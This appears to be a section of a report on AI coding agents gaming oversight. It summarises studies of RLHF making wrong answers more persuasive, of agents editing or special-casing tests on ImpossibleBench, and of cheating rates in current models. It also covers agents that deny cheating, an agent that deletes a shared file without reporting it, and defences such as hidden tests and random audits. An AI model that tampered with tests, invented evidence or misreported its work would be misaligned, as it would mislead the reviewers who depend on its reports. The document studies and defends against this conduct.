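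Having a person write the purpose, as Rootly and Laravel recommend, helps with the kind of falsehood that the models were worst at catching. If the person who asked for the change writes that a basket of exactly $40 before tax should qualify, a reviewer or a model can compare the code with a statement the agent did not help write. This works only if the person writes it themselves. Someone in a hurry can paste in the agent's version, and a sincere person can still be wrong about what the agent did. It is safer for the person to state only the goal, and claims about the code should rest on evidence that someone can check.

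### When training rewards approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, usually by having another model predict people's ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training can make a model's mistakes more convincing without anyone intending it.

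In the programming part of the study, the researchers found that people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. Each problem had about 34 tests on average, but the researchers rewarded a small model for passing only the two simplest. This reward stood in for human approval, and no person rated the programs during training. Afterward, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

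In the other part, the model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. The reward here came from two versions of a model that predicted human ratings. The judges had three minutes per answer.

| Wrong answers that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading questions, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
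| Reading questions, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed in any of the three experiments, while people's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated logic. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The model had learned to pass the checks that people used, which in this case didn't include a tidy layout. On the reading questions, it learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics.

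Later work casts doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is weak evidence of how strongly ordinary training has this effect. Better evidence that training can teach a model to hide its mistakes or its reasons comes from experiments built to test for it, such as the sneaky prover and the loan summaries in the MONA study.

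The obvious defence is to reward correct answers instead of reviewers' approval during training, and to use people's opinions only to evaluate the finished model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, their model gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong, although the same bugs may have affected that comparison.

This defence has the same drawbacks as the prover-verifier game. Most software has no known answer to reward, and rewarding only correctness can make the work unreadable. Even if developers don't reward approval directly, agents can easily be selected for it in other ways. A developer who trains a model on merged pull requests trains it on work that reviewers approved, including changes they approved out of habit. Customers who switch to whichever agent gets the most code merged also select for approval, whatever reward its developer used.

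### Tampering with tests

If developers reward an agent for passing tests instead of for gaining approval, the agent has a reason to exploit the tests. It might edit a failing test, or write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving agents coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. The researchers changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the shop example, the instructions might promise free delivery from $40, while a test passes only if a $45 basket is charged for delivery. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken the rules.

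GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on real open-source projects when the researchers changed one expected value, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On shorter, self-contained problems with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an agent can usually succeed honestly, and the models are more than a year old.

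The study also doesn't establish the agents' intent. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and justified this as "backward compatibility" (keeping older programs working). The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. A model checking the work for cheating accepted the explanation.

Zhong and colleagues tried several defences:

| Defence | Effect | Limit |
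|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests from the agent | Cheating fell almost to zero | Agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Let the agent read the tests but not edit them | Agents could no longer pass by changing a test | They could still write code that treats the test as a special case |
| Let the agent stop and call for a person | GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12% | It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 |
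| Give stricter instructions | GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% on short problems | It fell only from 66% to 54% on larger projects |
| Have another model look for cheating | It caught 86–89% of cases on short problems | It caught 42–65% on larger projects |

A team can give the agent one set of tests to work with and run a second, hidden set before merging. This keeps most of the benefit of visible tests, but someone has to write the second set. StrongDM does something similar by keeping its scenarios outside the codebase. Hidden tests become less useful if the agent sees the results and retries many times, because each failure reveals something about the tests. Even with visible tests, allowing repeated attempts with feedback raised average cheating from 33% to 38%, while success on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

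Letting an agent call for a person takes little effort, and it allows the agent to say honestly that it can't complete a task. Someone has to answer the call, and the team has a reason to treat "I couldn't do this" as an acceptable result when comparing agents.

Developers can also try to stop models from learning to cheat. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "inoculation prompting", which means training a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that explicitly ask it to cheat. The model doesn't learn to cheat, perhaps because the examples teach it to follow a request rather than to cheat in general.

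### Current cheating rates

The newest models differ enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its rates are averages over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
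|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition goes beyond tests to include both reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

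Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, which suggests that a team can reduce gaming considerably by choosing a different model. The tracker's tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't measure how much models have improved.

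Other recent tests are less encouraging. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore a poor way to detect cheating.

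The studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they did, while CyberScoop reports that AISI found no such relationship and that AISI's researchers attributed the differences to training.

Telling agents not to cheat still helps, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks with and without rules against cheating. The strictest rules, which listed the forbidden behavior and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four of the models cheated more when told not to.

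It is hard to know how common test tampering is in everyday work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which a model labeled 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can report only what they notice, so the collection misses any agent that weakens a test and gets its change merged unnoticed.

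### Random deep audits

A team can pick a few merged changes at random and examine them thoroughly to look for gaming that its usual checks miss. An engineer might spend several hours on each, running the code, writing new tests, comparing the description with the diff and reading the trace. The choice has to be random, because a team that audits only suspicious changes will miss gaming in the ones that look fine.

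Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week, 30 of which have a seriously false description or a weakened test. If it audits 20 changes a week and the auditor spots 60% of the problems, it will find one bad change about every three weeks, or about 19 a year. That is enough for a rough estimate of how common bad changes are. The team could also check whether changes with polished descriptions have fewer defects. But nearly all of the 30 bad changes each week would stay in the code, so audits are mainly a way to measure the problem.

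People who know about random audits may be more careful, but there is no reason to expect this of an agent unless the findings affect its instructions, its training or the team's choice of model. If developers reward a model directly for passing audits, it may learn to satisfy the auditors without doing good work. Developers can reduce this risk by using some audits only for evaluation.

Audits also depend on the auditors' skill, and those in Shenoy and colleagues' study were poor at spotting sabotage. A team can measure its own auditors by planting faults and counting how many they find, although planted faults may be easier to spot than ones an agent has hidden.

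Audits of the models themselves can fail too. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn it of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behavior involved, including a security exercise that, like ImpossibleBench tasks, has no permitted solution.
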